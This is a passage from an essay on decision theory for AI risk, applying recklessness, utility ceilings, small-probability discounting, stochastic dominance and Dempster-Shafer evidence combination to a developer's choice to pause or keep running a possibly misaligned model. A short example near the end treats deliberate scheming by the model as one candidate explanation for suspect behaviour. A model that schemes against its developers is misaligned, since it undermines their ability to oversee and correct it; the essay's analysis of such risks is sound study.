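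Tarsney allows people to have no settled preference between a sure benefit and a long shot, as long as their choices are consistent with one another, and so does not conclude that everyone should be reckless. This is reasonable for an individual but gives a developer little help, since a developer without a preference still has to pause the model or keep it running.

### Arguments against it

Russell replies to Wilkinson that reckless people have the same trouble with new information. Suppose a reckless person can choose either of two independent St Petersburg games, and the second pays $1 more at every stage. For simplicity, assume each dollar is as valuable as the last. This person prefers the second game. But if the casino first announces what the second game would pay, that amount will be finite, and an unplayed St Petersburg game is worth more than any finite sum. The person therefore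 switches to the first game, whatever amount is announced.

Wilkinson's argument assumes that if one option would be no better than another whatever the answer to some question, then it is no better now. The reckless person violates this assumption. Russell proves that the assumption contradicts recklessness in general, given the principle about reaching every level of value, so Wilkinson's premises cannot all be true.

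Russell and Yoaav Isaacs turn the point into an argument about the value of information. Choosing after learning more should be at least as good as choosing now. But in the example, free and accurate information always leaves the reckless person with the game they originally considered worse.

Russell also defends ceilings against the objection about the distant galaxy. A game *W* creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives, with St Petersburg odds. Games *X* and *Y* have the same odds but create one life fewer at each stage, so *W* is better than either. One extra coin can link the games. If it lands heads, *X* creates one life and *Y* creates twice as many as *W*, minus one. If it lands tails, *X* and *Y* swap. Together they always create as many lives as two copies of *W*. If what happens in one galaxy never affected the value of what happens in another, two copies of *W* would be both better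 than *X* and *Y* together and exactly as good. People who put no limit on the value of happy lives must therefore also accept some dependence on distant events.

Russell does not take a position on recklessness, because weaker versions of the same principles support it. The objections also depend on prospects with no largest possible outcome. If the developer counts only people alive today, the loss cannot exceed eight billion deaths, and none of these contradictions arises. They become relevant if the developer counts future generations without limiting their number.

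Infinite benefits cause a further problem. If a tiny chance of a sufficiently long life is better than a good life for certain, the same tiny chance of living forever must be better too. Beckstead and Thomas imagine reckless descendants who could build a utopia but instead spend nearly everything searching for infinite value. The descendants keep searching even as they become increasingly certain that the search is hopeless, because they are never certain enough to stop.

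Many decision theorists impose a ceiling just to keep infinities out of their calculations. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, argues that this is unnecessary. In ordinary arithmetic, a St Petersburg game, the same game with doubled prizes, and a 50% chance of playing the original game all have infinite expected value, so nobody can use it to rank them. Ord uses the hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers of different sizes. Adding 1 forever gives running totals of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Ord calls the infinite number with that pattern *ω*. Adding 2 forever gives 2*ω*.

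Ord values the St Petersburg game by adding up the contributions in order of prize size. The total for prizes up to *n* is log₂ *n*, rounded down, so the whole game is worth log₂ *ω*, rounded down. A 50% chance of playing is worth half as much, as common sense suggests. However, the answer depends on the order of the sum. Adding up the contributions toss by toss gives *ω*, which is far larger.

Ord's method removes a technical reason for having a ceiling, but it is still reckless, as Ord acknowledges, because it ranks any ordinary chance of an infinite benefit above every finite benefit. Ord's best guess is that the solution lies in limits on what morality can demand of people. On that view, a pause could be the better choice without being morally required.

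### Ceilings on benefits

A ceiling on benefits has the opposite effect from a ceiling on losses. Before building the spending model described earlier, Charles Jones published a paper in 2024 on how much extinction risk society should accept in return for faster economic growth. *‘The AI Dilemma’*, an online summary and extension of that paper, explains its simplest model. Society runs an AI that raises growth but carries a yearly risk of extinction, and then switches it off for good. The best time to stop is when

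value of a year of life = growth rate ÷ yearly extinction risk

where the value of a year of life is measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 in the United States today. It rises as people get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them while an extra year of life still matters a great deal. How quickly it rises depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how fast the benefit of extra consumption falls. The table shows the results for 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk.

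| Utility from consumption | Best time to run the AI | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| No ceiling (logarithmic) | 40 years | 33% |
| Ceiling 17% above today's level | 4.5 years | 4% |
| Ceiling 8% above today's level | 2.4 years | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, society should never switch the AI on under any of the three assumptions, because 10% ÷ 2% is 5, which is below 6. If the AI would instead make everyone infinitely rich at once, any risk short of certain extinction is acceptable under logarithmic utility. With the higher of the two ceilings, and no growth otherwise, the highest acceptable risk is one in seven.

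Jones's exception is AI that makes people live longer. Extra years of life are the same kind of thing that extinction takes away, so they don't lose value the way extra consumption does. If 1% of people die each year, life expectancy is 100 years, and halving the death rate doubles it. Someone who discounts their own future by 1% a year should accept an extinction risk of up to 25% for that change, even with no increase in consumption. The exception is large because many developers expect their models to speed up medical research.

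The summary's author also tests a six-month delay that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming the AI would raise growth to 30%. In most cases, the delay does more harm than good because it postpones the growth. That result applies to a pause on all advanced AI. Pausing one model for four weeks while its rivals keep running would delay much less growth.

### Is an AI catastrophe a long shot?

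Most forecasters think the probability of an AI catastrophe over a century is more than tiny, contrary to what people assume when they dismiss the risk as a Pascal's mugging. The earlier estimates of the chance of extinction or a comparable disaster from AI by 2100 were 0.12% from sceptics, 3% from the median AI expert and 20% from concerned experts. Governments and individuals regularly pay to reduce risks of that size.

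The risk from one model in one month is much smaller. Suppose the risk is spread evenly over about 1,000 four-week periods and 100 models, and that pausing a model removes its share. The table shows what the developer should do about an average model.

| Estimate for all AI by 2100 | One model, four weeks | No ceiling | $1 quadrillion ceiling | $10 trillion ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 1.2 in 100 million | Pause | Keep | Keep |
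| 3% | 3 in 10 million | Pause | Pause | Keep |
| 20% | 2 in a million | Pause | Pause | Keep |

Without a ceiling, a developer would have to pause every model every month even on the sceptics' estimate, which amounts to a ban. The concerned experts' estimate would not justify pausing an average model under the lowest ceiling, but a model that has just shown signs of misalignment is not average. If it is 100 times as dangerous as the average, its risk on the 3% estimate is 3 in 100,000, and the developer should pause it even with the $10 trillion ceiling.

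Tarsney compares reducing the risk of extinction to voting. One vote almost never decides an election, but a candidate's chance of winning may be close to even, and each vote shifts it slightly. Likewise, a developer who pauses a model slightly changes a risk that may be several per cent.

Dividing the risk into small shares doesn't bias an expected-loss calculation. With the $1 quadrillion ceiling and the 3% estimate, one pause costs $200 million and prevents an expected loss of $300 million. All 100,000 pauses together would cost $20 trillion and prevent an expected loss of $30 trillion, the same ratio. But if every developer treated probabilities below one in a million as zero, none would pause an average model, and together they would accept the whole 3% risk.

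## Ignoring very small probabilities

Small-probability discounting treats any probability below a cut-off as zero, without capping the size of the loss. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), Kosonen traces the idea from Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it as a solution to the St Petersburg game, to the philosopher Bradley Monton. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Monton argues that people who always maximise expected utility can needlessly end up, with high probability, "poor and on death's door".

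In the simplest version, the developer drops every outcome whose probability is below the cut-off, scales up the remaining probabilities to add up to 1, and calculates the expected loss as usual. Suppose the cut-off is one in a million and the model in the pause example has a one-in-two-million chance of causing extinction within four weeks. If extinction is counted as a loss of $80 quadrillion, the ordinary expected loss is $40 billion, so the developer should pause. With the cut-off, the expected loss is zero and the developer keeps the model running.

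### Negligible risks in regulation

Regulators ignore small risks for the more practical reason that nobody has time to investigate every hazard. Lawyers call such risks "de minimis", or too small to matter. In 1973 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed to accept traces of cancer-causing animal drugs in meat if the lifetime risk of cancer was below one in 100 million. Four years later it chose one in a million instead. Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses a one-in-a-million risk of death per year as a guide to what is broadly acceptable. Over a lifetime, that allows about 70 times as much risk as the FDA's later limit.

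The law doesn't always let regulators ignore very small probabilities. In 1987 a US appeals court stopped the FDA from approving two dyes with estimated cancer risks of one in 9 million and one in 19 billion, because Congress had banned any colouring that causes cancer.

The probability levels below which regulators ignore a risk were meant for the risk to one person. If a chemical gives each of eight billion people a one-in-a-million chance of death, about 8,000 people die. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone gives each person the same risk, and the expected number of deaths is also 8,000, but if it happens, nobody is left. A regulator would need a separate argument for ignoring a one-in-a-million chance of that outcome.

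### Where to put the cut-off

The table shows four cut-offs, what a St Petersburg ticket is worth under each, and what a developer should do about two possible chances of extinction. The eighteenth-century French scholars Buffon and Condorcet based their cut-offs on risks of death that sensible people don't worry about.

| Cut-off | Basis | Value of a ticket | Chance of 1 in 100,000 | Chance of 1 in 10 million |
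|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | A 56-year-old man's chance of dying within a day | $13 | Keep | Keep |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | The difference between that chance at 47 and at 37 | $17 | Pause | Keep |
| Regulators, 1 in a million | Convention | $19 | Pause | Keep |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | Roughly, 50 tails in a row | $50 | Pause | Pause |

Monton says the choice of which small probabilities to ignore is subjective within reason. That may be acceptable for someone buying a lottery ticket, but it's harder to defend when a company is choosing how much risk to impose on everyone else.

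A cut-off changes the decision only if it is above the break-even probability, which for extinction is 2.5 in a billion. Monton's cut-off is millions of times lower, so a developer could not use it to avoid a pause. It would matter to someone who counts the 10<sup>52</sup> future lives that Nick Bostrom suggested, because the break-even probability would then be about 2 in 10<sup>51</sup>.

Any sharp cut-off also makes the expected loss jump. With a cut-off of one in a million, a 1.01-in-a-million chance of extinction adds about $81 billion, while a 0.99-in-a-million chance adds nothing. A forum post, *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, defends a smooth version, in which the weight of a probability falls gradually to zero. This removes the jump but doesn't show how small a probability must be to get zero weight.

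Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* separates two reasons for ignoring probabilities below a cut-off. One is that the chance is known to be small, such as the chance of 20 tails in a row. The other is that the estimate is small but the evidence for it is poor. A developer's estimate of extinction risk rests on poor evidence, but that is an odd reason to round it down to zero. The safety argument behind the estimate may be flawed, which usually means the true risk could be much higher.

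### Splitting one risk and adding up many

Suppose a developer ignores outcomes with a probability below one in a million, and the chance of catastrophe within four weeks is one in 10,000. Four weeks contain 672 hours, so the chance of a catastrophe in any particular hour is about 1.5 in 10 million. If the developer treats a catastrophe in each hour as a separate outcome, they can ignore all 672 outcomes, although the total probability is 100 times the cut-off.

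Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, describes a game whose outcomes really are different. It pays a random whole number of dollars from −1 up to some very large number. If the top prize is $2 million, each result has a probability of about one in two million, and the average prize is about $1 million. The game is plainly worth playing, but someone with a one-in-a-million cut-off would have to ignore every possible result.

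Kosonen considers treating equally good outcomes as one outcome. This helps with the hours if the catastrophe is equally bad whenever it happens, but not with Pruss's game or with catastrophes that kill slightly different numbers of people. The forum post suggests merging outcomes of similar size, such as those within a factor of ten of each other. Its author concedes that this fails for a gamble with two million equally likely prizes, each 100 times as large as the one before.

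Even when it's clear what counts as one outcome, simple discounting can make people indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, as Barrington (2022) observes in *Deontological decision theory*. A developer who ignores a one-in-two-million chance of extinction would not pay a dollar to cut it to one in two billion, even though that would reduce the expected loss by almost $40 billion.

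One repair is to use the ignored outcomes to break ties, but Kosonen shows that someone who does this can still choose an option that is certain to be no better than the alternative and might be worse. For example, a lottery might offer a 50% chance of $10, a 1% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing. With a cut-off of 3%, the $100 prize is ignored, and rescaling the other probabilities gives a value of $5.05. If the prize is then raised from $10 to $100 in an outcome with a 1% probability, the chance of $100 becomes 2%, still below the cut-off, and the chance of $10 falls to 49%. The value falls to $5.00, so someone using this rule prefers the original lottery to the improved one.

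Small risks can also add up across decisions. A thousand decisions, each with a risk just under one in a million, carry a total risk of about one in a thousand. The forum post uses seatbelts as an example. The chance of dying on a 500-mile drive is about one in a million, so a driver who ignored risks below that level on each ordinary trip would never wear a seatbelt, and would face a lifetime risk of dying on the road of about one in 100.

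### Ignoring the tails instead

Tail discounting, which Kosonen treats as one of the most plausible versions, solves the splitting problem. The developer ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores those at each end whose total probability equals the cut-off. However finely the catastrophes in the hourly example are divided, they stay together at the bad end, with a total probability of one in 10,000. The developer ignores only the worst millionth, so 99% of the risk still counts. Tail discounting also handles the improved lottery correctly. It values the original and improved lotteries at about $5.11 each, and ordinary expected value then breaks the tie in favour of the improved one.

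However, extinction may not be in the tail. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 1% chance that the future will contain so much suffering that extinction would have been better. The worst millionth of outcomes then consists entirely of such futures, so even a one-in-two-million chance of extinction counts in full. A developer who adopted tail discounting to avoid a pause might have to pause anyway.

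Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for choosing which outcomes to ignore, including tail discounting, either recommends some long shots, just as expected value does, or leads to circular preferences. Kosonen gives an example of how circular preferences can arise when someone ignores unlikely states of the world instead of unlikely outcomes. A machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the cut-off is 2%.

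- Ticket *A* pays $1,000 on 1 or 2, and otherwise nothing.
- Ticket *B* always pays $10.
- Ticket *C* pays $1,000 on 1, and otherwise $1.

*A* beats *B*, because its 2% chance of $1,000 is just large enough to count and is worth $20. *B* beats *C*, because the 1% chance doesn't count and $10 is more than $1. But *C* beats *A*. These two tickets pay the same amount on 1 but different amounts on 2, so 1 and 2 are separate states in this comparison. Each has a probability of 1%, so neither counts. When both are ignored, *C* pays $1 and *A* pays nothing.

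### Paying to lose

Tail discounting also exposes people to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves them worse off whatever happens. Kosonen adapts one from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. Suppose the cut-off is 1%, and a discounter holds a lottery with a 98% chance of paying $1. In the remaining 2% of cases, the discounter either wins $1 or loses $1 million, depending on a coin toss.

1. Before the draw, a trader offers to replace the lottery with an identical one that pays half a cent less in every case. The trader also promises that, if the discounter refuses and the coin toss comes up, the discounter can swap it for nothing at all.
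2. The discounter knows they would accept that swap, because a 50% chance of losing $1 million is terrible. Refusing the first trade therefore means a 98% chance of $1 and a 2% chance of nothing. After removing 1% from each end, this is worth about 99 cents.
3. The lottery with half a cent less has only a 1% chance of the $1 million loss, which the discounter ignores. It is worth 99.5 cents, so the discounter accepts the first trade.

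The discounter now holds the original lottery minus half a cent, and could have kept the original by refusing both trades. The discounter would make the same trade however large the loss was, even if it was $1 trillion.

Nobody is likely to offer a developer these trades, but the same mistake could affect emergency planning. Suppose there is a one-in-100,000 chance that tests will reveal a serious fault next month, and that running the model after such a result would carry a 5% chance of extinction. The developer would certainly pause then. Today, though, the chance that the fault appears and the model then kills everyone is one in two million, so a developer with a one-in-a-million cut-off would ignore it. The chance of having to pay for a pause is ten times the cut-off and would still count. A promise to pause in an emergency therefore looks like a cost with no benefit, and under simple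 discounting the developer would pay up to $2,000 to get out of it.

The discounter could escape the money pump by planning to refuse both trades and keep the original lottery, then sticking to that plan. But if the 2% case arose, they would have to accept a 50% chance of losing $1 million when they could walk away, and Kosonen thinks no reasonable view recommends that.

Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* replies that some of the standard objections only affect the less plausible ways of resisting long shots, and that the others also affect people who accept long shots. This is partly right, since Kosonen grants that people with no limit on utility are open to money pumps too. But if the developer counts only people alive today, using expected loss is safe from those money pumps, while discounting small probabilities isn't.

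### Stochastic dominance

In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) tries to avoid favouring tiny chances of huge payoffs without choosing a probability cut-off. The method relies on stochastic dominance, the relation in Wilkinson's Indus Valley argument. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a coin lands heads and another pays $2 if it lands tails. The $2 ticket dominates because both have a 50% chance of paying at least $1, but only it can pay $2.

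Tarsney keeps the usual rule against choosing a dominated option, but proposes that people may choose any other option. This seems far too permissive at first. Compare doing nothing with a gamble that has a 50% chance of saving two lives and a 50% chance of causing one death. The gamble is more likely to save two lives, and doing nothing is more likely to avoid a death, so neither dominates and the proposal allows either choice.

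That changes if the person cares about how well the world goes overall and is unsure how well the rest of it will go. We can measure everything in lives and pick any total *T*.

1. The gamble lifts the world to *T* if it succeeds and the rest of the world falls short of *T* by two lives or less.
2. It drops the world below *T* if it fails and the rest of the world reaches *T* with less than one life to spare.
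3. Success and failure are equally likely, so the gamble improves the chance of reaching *T* if the two-life range in step 1 is more probable than the one-life range in step 2.
4. If the uncertainty about the rest of the world covers thousands of lives, neighbouring totals are almost equally likely, and the wider range is about twice as probable.

The same is true for every *T*, so the gamble now dominates. The argument works only if the probability of more extreme totals falls at an exponential rate or slower, which rules out a normal distribution because its tails fall too fast.

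The result can be very close to that of expected value. In Tarsney's example, the person is 95% sure that the outcome in the rest of the world will be within 500 lives of a central estimate. The gamble has a fixed 50% chance of causing one death, and Tarsney varies its chance of saving two lives. The gamble has the higher expected value if that chance is above 25%, and it dominates if the chance is above about 25.2%.

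The result is different for a gamble that almost always loses one life but has a tiny chance *p* of saving an enormous number. Success can raise the chance of reaching any total by at most *p*, however many lives it saves. With the same background uncertainty, the likely loss of one life lowers the chance of reaching the most likely totals by about 0.3%. If *p* is below that, the gamble can't dominate.

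For the pause example, suppose the uncertainty has the same shape but the 95% range extends about $30 trillion, or three million deaths, on either side of the central estimate.

| Loss | Break-even probability | Pausing dominates above | Keeping dominates below |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.2 | 0.20001 | 0.19999 |
| $100 billion | 0.002 | 0.00201 | 0.00199 |
| $10 trillion | 2 in 100,000 | 3.2 in 100,000 | 1.2 in 100,000 |
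| $80 quadrillion | 2.5 in a billion | 2 in 100,000 | Less than 1 in 10<sup>3,000</sup> |

If the probability falls between the values in the last two columns, the developer may either pause the model or keep it running. That range is tiny for a $100 billion loss, but for extinction it includes almost every probability below 2 in 100,000. The probabilities above which pausing dominates are the same as the break-even probabilities under the exponential loss formula with a $10 trillion ceiling. But in the range below them, a developer with that ceiling must keep the model running, while stochastic dominance also permits a pause.

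The developer's uncertainty about the world thus replaces an arbitrary cut-off. This has an advantage over picking a number, because evidence can inform how uncertain the developer should be. If the range were 100 times wider, pausing would dominate for any chance of extinction above 2 in 10 million.

The bottom row is less secure than the others, because Tarsney assumes that the rest of the world's value doesn't depend on the choice or its result. But extinction would also end the wars, epidemics and recoveries that make the future uncertain. The assumption is safer for uncertainty about things extinction can't change, such as how good life was in the past or whether there is life elsewhere. A developer who considers these irrelevant has much less background uncertainty, so stochastic dominance will rarely settle whether to pause.

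### One model for a month, or ten for a decade

Suppose a developer runs ten models, and each has an independent one-in-two-million chance of causing extinction in every four-week period. A decade has 130 such periods, so the total risk is about 6.5 in 10,000. The table uses a one-in-a-million cut-off and the same background uncertainty as before.

| Decision | Risk removed | Cost | Expected loss | Cut-off | Stochastic dominance |
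|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one model for four weeks | 5 in 10 million | $200 million | Pause | Keep | Either |
| Keep all ten switched off for a decade | 6.5 in 10,000 | $260 billion | Pause | Pause | Either |
| Pause all ten for four weeks and repair a shared fault | 6.5 in 10,000 | $2 billion | Pause | Pause | Pause |

With the cut-off, the developer should keep each model running every month but should not run the fleet for a decade. Even for a single model, planning just three periods ahead changes the answer. Stochastic dominance doesn't have this problem, because the cost of the decade-long shutdown grows along with the risk it removes. It requires a pause only in the bottom row, where a single $2 billion repair prevents ten years of risk. The developer still needs to consider the whole decade there, because most of the repair's benefit comes after the first month.

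Monton deals with the problem of a thousand small risks adding up by judging similar choices together, and the forum post likewise applies the cut-off to a policy of wearing seatbelts instead of to each trip. But somebody has to decide which choices belong together. A developer that wanted to keep selling its models could review them weekly, one at a time, so that the risk in each review stayed below the cut-off. A regulator could prevent this by fixing the period and the set of models in advance, as health agencies do when they specify a year or a lifetime.

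The group could also include other companies. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many defence systems, each with its own operator and a negligible chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance, nobody fires, although together they would probably have succeeded. Judging their choices together solves this, but then what one operator should do depends on how many others exist, even if it can't affect them. Similarly, an AI developer might have to pause because its rivals run similar models, but could ignore the same risk if it were the only company.

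Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that when people consider the whole series of decisions a choice belongs to, all but the most risk-averse would prefer to choose the option with the highest expected value every time. If that is right, a developer who groups decisions widely enough to avoid the seatbelt mistake has little reason left to ignore probabilities below a cut-off.

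But small risks add up only if they are separate. Kosonen points out that if a vast number of people each paid Pascal's mugger, the chance that any of them would get the reward would still be tiny, because either the mugger has magical powers or he doesn't. Suppose the ten models could cause extinction only if they all shared some hidden ability, and the chance of that is one in two million. Running all of them for a decade would then carry at most that risk, which the developer could ignore under the cut-off no matter how it grouped its decisions.

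## Using ranges of probability instead of single numbers

To apply a cut-off of one in a million, a developer has to know whether a risk is above or below it. Calculating expected loss also requires a single probability for each outcome, but the evidence about a suspect AI model may be consistent with more than one. With imprecise probability, the developer instead uses the set of all probabilities consistent with the evidence.

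Suppose the catastrophe in the pause example would cost $100 billion, and its chance within four weeks could be anything from 0.0001 to 0.01. The expected loss from keeping the model running then ranges from $10 million to $1 billion. Pausing costs $200 million whichever probability is correct.

### Why not take an average?

If the developer instead averages over the range, the decision can depend on how it describes the risk. Suppose it treats every probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 as equally likely. The average is then 0.00505 and the expected loss is $505 million, so the developer should pause. It could also describe the same risk as one catastrophe in every 100 to 10,000 four-week periods. If it treats every number of periods in that range as equally likely, the average probability is about 0.00047 and the expected loss is $47 million, so it should keep the model running.

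Both calculations are supposed to express ignorance, yet they lead to opposite choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) credits the general form of this argument to Jacob Chandler. A set of probabilities avoids the problem because the developer doesn't have to say how likely each probability in the set is.

Many people also treat unknown odds differently from known ones. In a problem Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the reverse.

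Someone who judges each bet by its worst possible odds would choose red over blue, because red has exactly a 1/3 chance of winning and blue may have none. They would also choose "blue or yellow" over "red or yellow", because the chance of winning is exactly 2/3 with the first and could be as low as 1/3 with the second.

### Belief and plausibility

Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s, is a way to build a probability range from evidence. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends it for AI catastrophes and explains it by asking how likely a six-sided die is to land on a star when you have seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank.

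You have seen one face with a star and two blank faces, which suggests a 1/3 chance of a star. The other three faces could all be blank or all have stars, so the chance could be anywhere from 1/6, which Lohn calls the Belief in a star, to 4/6, which is the Plausibility of a star.

Lohn writes such a state of knowledge as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). For the die they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is *C*, Plausibility is *C* + *I*, and the probability leaves ignorance out:

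*p* = *C* ÷ (*C* + *N*)

Very different triplets can therefore give the same probability. Lohn's main example is the 0.25 that the concerned experts gave for an existential catastrophe.

| Certain it will happen | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.25 | 0.997 |

Lohn suggests asking experts for the probability of a catastrophe, and also how strong the evidence is that it will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An expert with no ignorance thinks the evidence is complete and mostly against a catastrophe, while one with an ignorance of 0.996 has almost no evidence either way.

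Some disagreements might then be about how much is unknown. The sceptics' 0.001 and the concerned experts' 0.25 could both be consistent with a Belief of 0.0005, if the sceptics were 0.4995 certain that no catastrophe would happen and the concerned experts only 0.0015 certain. But these sceptics would have to accept a Plausibility of about 0.5, which few of them would. Lohn also doubts this reading, because the two groups' stated reasons suggest that they disagree about the evidence for a catastrophe as well.

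The formula for *p* also gives strange results when there is no evidence against an event. If an expert assigns 0.01 to a catastrophe and leaves the other 0.99 unassigned, the formula gives a probability of 0.01 ÷ 0.01, or 1. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (Denœux, 2018) describes another conversion, due to Philippe Smets, that divides the unassigned amount equally between the outcomes. In this case, it gives a probability of 0.505.

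The formula used to convert a range into a single probability can determine whether a developer pauses a model. The range from 0.0001 to 0.01 corresponds to a triplet of 0.0001, 0.99 and 0.0099. Lohn's formula turns this into a probability of about 0.0001 and an expected loss of $10 million, so the developer keeps the model running. Smets's conversion gives 0.00505 and $505 million, so the developer pauses it. Keeping both ends of the range is safer than reducing it to one number.

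Denœux explains that, for a single triplet, Belief and Plausibility are the lowest and highest probabilities that can result from dividing up the ignorance. Lohn warns that this interpretation can fail once an analyst has combined judgments from experts who contradict each other.

### Combining experts, and Zadeh's counterexample

Dempster's rule combines two independent experts' judgements by multiplying their numbers. If one expert's certainty of a catastrophe is 0.15 and the other's is 0.2, their agreement on it is 0.03. One expert's certainty of an outcome multiplied by the other's ignorance also counts towards that outcome. One expert's certainty of a catastrophe multiplied by the other's certainty of none is conflict. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest to total 1, while Ronald Yager's rival rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

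Lohn works through the case of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. The results depend heavily on what they mean by the remaining 85% and 80%.

| Meaning of the remainder | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
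| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| The same | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |
| The same | Logarithmic pooling | 0.052 | 0.75 |

Lohn accounts for reliability by multiplying both certainties by 0.3 and counting the rest as ignorance. Logarithmic pooling applies geometric pooling to both certainties and the ignorance value.

Dempster's rule can dangerously understate the risk when experts have read the same evidence. Suppose two experts each assign 1% to the $100 billion catastrophe and 99% to no catastrophe, leaving nothing for ignorance. Either estimate alone gives an expected loss of $1 billion, and the developer would pause the model. Dempster's rule combines them into a probability of about 0.0001, so the expected loss falls to about $10 million and the developer keeps the model running. The rule treats each expert's 99% as separate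 evidence against a catastrophe. If both experts started from the fact that catastrophes are rare, it counts that fact twice. Yager's rule gives a range from 0.0001 to about 0.02.

Zadeh (1986), in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, criticised Dempster's rule for a different reason. In the best-known example, which *Peeling algorithm on Zadeh's Example* works through, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure of concussion. Each gives a 1% chance to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both doctors consider possible, and multiplying their probabilities for it gives 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and rescales the remainder to 1, so the combined result is that the patient certainly has a brain tumour.

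Suppose two teams investigate a suspect AI model. One gives a 99% probability to a faulty test, the other gives 99% to poisoned training data, and each gives the remaining 1% to deliberate scheming. Dempster's rule for combining evidence then makes scheming certain, because it is the only explanation that both teams consider possible.

Defenders of Dempster's rule can reply that the problem comes from the doctors' zero probabilities. One doctor has ruled out concussion and the other has ruled out meningitis, so if both are right, only the tumour is left. If the analyst treats each doctor as 90% reliable, the rule gives the tumour a Belief of about 1% and the other two diagnoses 47% each. This is a good reply, but it means that an analyst should always ask how reliable the experts are before using the rule. Sandia National Laboratories' *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* surveys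 other rules, and Lohn admits that none is always best.

### Decision rules for a range

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a formal justification in 1989 for choosing the option whose worst expected result, across the range of probabilities, is best. Under this rule, the developer in the pause example pauses the model, because the upper expected loss is $200 million for pausing it and $1 billion for keeping it. The rule is less extreme than comparing worst outcomes, because it still multiplies the $100 billion loss by a probability.

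More permissive rules exclude only options that are clearly bad. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several of them. Under maximality, the developer rejects an option only if some other option is better at every probability in the set. Under E-admissibility, an option must be best for at least one probability in the set. Keeping the model is better below the break-even probability of 0.002 and pausing is better above it, so both rules allow either choice.

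Maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are two options, but can differ when there are three. Suppose the developer could also restrict the model, which costs $120 million and removes half the risk. Restricting is never the cheapest option. It is cheaper than pausing only if the probability is below 0.0016, where keeping the model is even cheaper, and cheaper than keeping only if the probability is above 0.0024, where pausing is even cheaper. E-admissibility therefore excludes restricting, but maximality allows it because neither keeping nor pausing is better than restricting at every probability in the range.

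E-admissibility seems right here. If the developer tossed a coin to decide between keeping the model and pausing it, the expected cost would be $100 million plus half the risk, which is always $20 million less than the expected cost of restriction. Troffaes makes the same argument with a set of bets.

Leonid Hurwicz's rule takes a weighted average of the two ends of the range. If *w* is the weight on the pessimistic end, the developer should pause when

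*w* × $1 billion + (1 − *w*) × $10 million > $200 million

which is true when *w* is above about 19%. Denœux reports a theorem by Kenneth Arrow and Hurwicz that supports looking only at the extremes. Under four conditions and some technical assumptions, a choice made in complete ignorance can depend only on each option's best and worst consequences. The theorem doesn't tell the developer what weight to use, though, and in this example choosing a weight has the same effect as choosing a single probability. A weight of 19% amounts to using 0.002.

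| Rule | Loss of $1 billion | Loss of $100 billion | Loss of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst expectation | Keep | Pause | Pause |
| Maximality or E-admissibility | Keep | Either | Pause |
| Hurwicz, 10% on the pessimistic end | Keep | Keep | Pause |
| Hurwicz, 50% on the pessimistic end | Keep | Pause | Pause |

The rules can disagree only for losses between $20 billion and $2 trillion, the same range in which it was worth investigating the probability.

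In practice, the worst-expectation rule favours the option whose risks are better understood, which makes it less cautious than it looks. Suppose a pause would send users to a rival's untested model and add a chance of catastrophe between zero and 0.009. The upper expected loss of pausing is then $1.1 billion, which is higher than that of keeping the suspect model running. Under the rule, the developer should therefore keep it running, even though the rival's model may be perfectly safe.

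### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that no perfectly rational person uses ranges of probability, because there is no good rule for acting on them. Suppose someone thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is between 10% and 80%, cares only about money, and knows they will be offered two bets, one right after the other.

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
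- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both bets guarantees a $5 profit. Someone with a single probability will always accept at least one, because A is favourable if the chance of rain is below 60% and B is favourable if it is above 40%. With the range, each bet might be good or bad, so under a permissive rule the person may refuse A and then refuse B, giving up a certain $5.

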